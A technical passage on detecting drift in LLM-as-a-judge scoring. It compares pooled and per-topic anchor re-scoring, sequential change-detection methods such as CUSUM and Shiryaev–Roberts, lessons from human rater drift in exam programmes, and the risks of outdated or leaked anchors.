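Li's system monitors the product by topic but pools the anchors across all topics, so it is less likely to detect a change in the judge that affects only one topic. Zhang and Yang found that updating the judge from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 made it about a third of a standard deviation more lenient on research proposals but had no detectable effect on its scores for code. They conclude that a team should repeat an anchor check in every domain where it uses the judge.

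Li leaves separate anchors for each topic to future work, so the following estimates are new calculations from Li's settings, not experimental results. They assume six equally common topics and a judge change as large as the Gemini version change. They also assume that, for small shifts, the logarithm of a bettor's wealth grows roughly in proportion to the square of the shift.

If only one topic changes, the average over all the anchors moves a sixth as much, so the evidence builds up 36 times more slowly. Detecting the change with pooled anchors would take about 18,000 answers (498 × 36).

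With separate anchors, the full shift is visible in the affected topic. But there are now 60 bettors instead of ten, which raises the threshold from 100 to 600, so the logarithm of the wealth has to grow 1.39 times as much. If the total number of re-scorings stays the same, each topic gets a sixth of them. The delay is therefore about 498 × 1.39 × 6, or 4,200 answers.

| Anchor monitoring | Threshold | Delay if all topics change | Delay if one topic changes |
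|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 100 | 500 answers | 18,000 answers |
| Separate | 600 | Under 4,200 | 4,200 |
| Pooled and separate together | 200 and 1,200 | 570 | 4,600 |
| Separate, with 8.3 times as many re-scorings | 600 | Under 500 | 500 |

Running both monitors on the same re-scorings looks like the best value. Each monitor then gets half of the 10% limit on false alarms, and its delay grows by only 10–15%. Cutting the delay for a single topic to 500 answers would require the strong judge to re-score five anchors for every three new answers. By Li's measure, the whole system would then cost about twice as much as having the strong judge score every answer, compared with 0.64 times in the original design.

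Checking each topic separately also takes more labels. Dividing Li's 200 anchors among six topics leaves about 33 in each, while keeping 200 in each would take 1,200 anchors and, with five rubrics, 6,000 ratings. A small set may not represent its topic well. Suppose a judge's accuracy in one topic falls by ten percentage points because 12% of its verdicts change from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. The standard error of the measured fall is about six points with 33 anchors and 2.5 with 200. Re-scoring the same 33 anchors more often shortens the delay in detecting a shift but can't reduce this error.

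Zhang and Yang found that anchors can understate or overstate a shift. In their test of an update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the new judge was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on 48 anchors, but 0.73 stricter on 220 other proposals. For Gemma, the anchors overstated the shift, at 0.30 compared with 0.11. A quarter of the anchors were clean proposals and another quarter were flawed ones, so their mix differed from that of the larger pool.

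A large shift in one domain takes much less work to detect. Suppose the company labels 50 anchors in each of its ten domains, 500 in total, and re-scores 20 from each domain every day. In the betting example, with ten domains, it takes about 38 re-scorings to detect a fall in medication accuracy from 90% to 70%, so the company would typically detect it within two days. This requires 200 judge calls a day but no new labels.

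### Monitoring many domains for years

A bettor who keeps betting against an unchanged judge gradually loses money. In the medication example, the bettor's wealth typically shrinks by about 11% per verdict, so after 100 verdicts it is around a hundred-thousandth of a unit. If the judge then gets worse, the bettor first has to win back those losses, and the alarm takes nearly 100 further verdicts instead of 23. Smaller bets reduce these losses but delay the alarm. Li's experiments hardly tested this problem, because the change came after the first 300 answers, when there had been at most 60 re-scorings.

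One solution, the Shiryaev–Roberts method, adds a new bettor with one unit before every verdict. Their total wealth is

new total = (old total + 1) × (1 + λ(x − 0.1)).

Bettors who started recently haven't had time to lose their money, so the total can rise soon after a change. A false alarm will eventually occur, but if the alarm threshold is b, the average time until one is at least b verdicts.

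CUSUM, another common method, also discards old evidence against a change. *KAISEN* (2026) uses it to monitor clinical risk models for a growing gap in error rates between commercially insured patients and those who are uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. It updates a running total C after each window of 1,200 patients:

C = max(0, previous C + current gap − normal gap − 0.005).

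The total can't fall below zero, so a long period without change doesn't delay a later alarm. *KAISEN* reports both the delay in detecting a change and the average time between false alarms, since tuning a monitor to improve one can worsen the other.

In *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) extend this kind of monitoring to many data streams, such as the domains that a judge grades. They prove that if a method's average time to a false alarm is finite, its false discovery rate can reach 100%. If nothing has changed and the company waits for the first alarm, one will eventually come, and it will be false.

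They therefore limit the error in proportion to how long monitoring is expected to last. If the company accepts a 10% false discovery rate over an expected 1,000 rounds, with one re-scoring per domain in each round, the permitted rate is 0.1/1,000, or 0.0001 per round. A single domain then needs a total of 10/0.0001, or 100,000, to raise an alarm. In the medication example, this would take perhaps 60 to 75 re-scorings after the change. One of their methods lowers the threshold when several domains show strong evidence at once, so if two have changed, each needs only half the total.

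These methods require the company to know which domains to monitor. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends testing whether the joint pattern of inputs and errors has changed, which can reveal a shift in a subgroup even when overall performance is stable. The paper describes identifying that subgroup as an open problem. A general monitor can also be slow. Farran's method took much longer to detect drift in part of the data than drift in all of it.

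### What educational testing does about rater drift

Exam programmes have long had a similar problem with human raters, who can become stricter or more lenient between years. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US programme that tracks what school pupils know, requires "trend scoring". Current raters rescore answers from earlier years, and the programme compares the new scores with the original ones. If they differ, a change in pupils' results may be partly due to the raters. NAEP also uses old answers to decide whether raters are ready to start work.

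*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes two ways to choose old answers, either taking an equal number from each score level or keeping the original exam's mix. A company choosing medication anchors can do either. An equal split gives it more bad answers, which makes a shift toward leniency easier to detect. But the judge's average accuracy on those anchors won't match its accuracy on users' questions unless the company reweights the results.

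Drift in human scoring can be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay raters became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these changes moved scores by less than one point on tests with scales of 432 to 582 points. By contrast, one update in Sunkavalli's study of AI essay judges lowered scores by 133 points on a scale of 1,000. The comparison is imperfect because the human figure covers a whole test, not just an essay, but it suggests that AI judges need more frequent checks.

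Sunkavalli also tested whether re-scoring old essays works for AI judges. A paired comparison on 20 fixed essays had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five version changes. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays. Tracking the average score was more efficient than tracking agreement with human scores.

Testing programmes can also use a statistical model to separate raters' strictness from pupils' ability. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the many-facet Rasch model, in which

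log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = ability − item difficulty − rater severity − threshold for score k.

Here P_k is the probability that the rater gives score k. To apply this model to AI judges, a company could treat each version of the judge as a different rater and the quality of the product as the ability. But the standard model gives each rater a single severity for all items. To detect a shift in one domain, the company would have to add a separate term for each combination of judge version and domain.

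The model can separate changes in the raters from changes in the product only if the raters' work overlaps. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied human reviews of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. The agent seemed to stop improving after a stricter reviewer joined. Because two reviewers had scored the same batches of interviews, Zhang and Esposito could estimate how much stricter the new one was. After adjusting for this, they found that the agent's score had risen by 0.53 standard deviations in five months. A company can create the same overlap by having the old and new judges both grade some answers for a few weeks after an update.

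### When anchors stop working

Anchors show whether the judge has changed, but not whether it still suits users' questions and the company's standards, which *PromptOps* (2026) notes can also change. For example, if users start asking the assistant about a new type of drug, the judge may grade the answers badly while its scores on the old anchors stay the same.

The company therefore also needs fresh labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people label about 300 recent items a week, with extra weight on new products. At least three people rate each item, and the team compares both the judge and the individual raters with the majority label. If the items are unusually hard, the raters disagree more and the team accepts a lower score from the judge. The team also adds the new labels to the judge's training and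 validation data, which keeps its benchmark up to date. With ten domains, a company would average only about 30 labels per domain each week, so it might have to combine several weeks of labels to assess one domain.

Anchor labels can also become outdated. If medical advice changes, a label that was correct last year may now be wrong, and a judge that follows the new advice will appear to have got worse. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a process in which a drop in agreement can trigger checks of both the human raters and the judge. For medication, a pharmacist could review the anchor labels whenever the guidance changes.

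Replacing anchors can hide drift, because the baseline for a new anchor is the current judge's score, which includes any drift that has already occurred. The company can avoid this by replacing a few anchors at a time and adding new ones only while the judge's scores on the remaining anchors are stable. It should also keep the original baseline, because a series of small changes could otherwise go unnoticed.

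Anchors can also leak into the data that providers use to train new models. A judge that has memorised an anchor may score it correctly while doing worse on similar answers, so the anchors would hide the problem. In Zhang and Yang's study, the newer Qwen model could identify 29% of the research proposals, and the older one 12%. A newer judge may therefore know more of the test material, though this result doesn't prove that the proposals were in its training data.

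Sunkavalli tested for memorisation by giving judges the first 150 words of essays and checking whether they could continue the text. No judge showed signs of memorisation, though Sunkavalli notes that the test is weak. A company can reduce the risk by keeping its anchors private, leaving them out of prompts and training data, and using an account whose data the provider doesn't train on. It can also compare the judge's accuracy on old anchors with its accuracy on newly labelled answers of the same kind. If the judge is much more accurate on the old anchors, they may have leaked.

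Pinning a judge to a dated version reduces unexpected changes but doesn't rule them out. Zhang and Yang note that a provider can still change how it runs a pinned model, and Zhang and Esposito warn that the model behind a fixed name may change. Providers also withdraw old versions, and Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 while running a study. A company can avoid both problems by running an open-weight judge on its own computers and keeping a copy of the weights. If it rents a judge, it should save the judge's anchor scores while the old version is still available, because it may not be able to compare the versions later.
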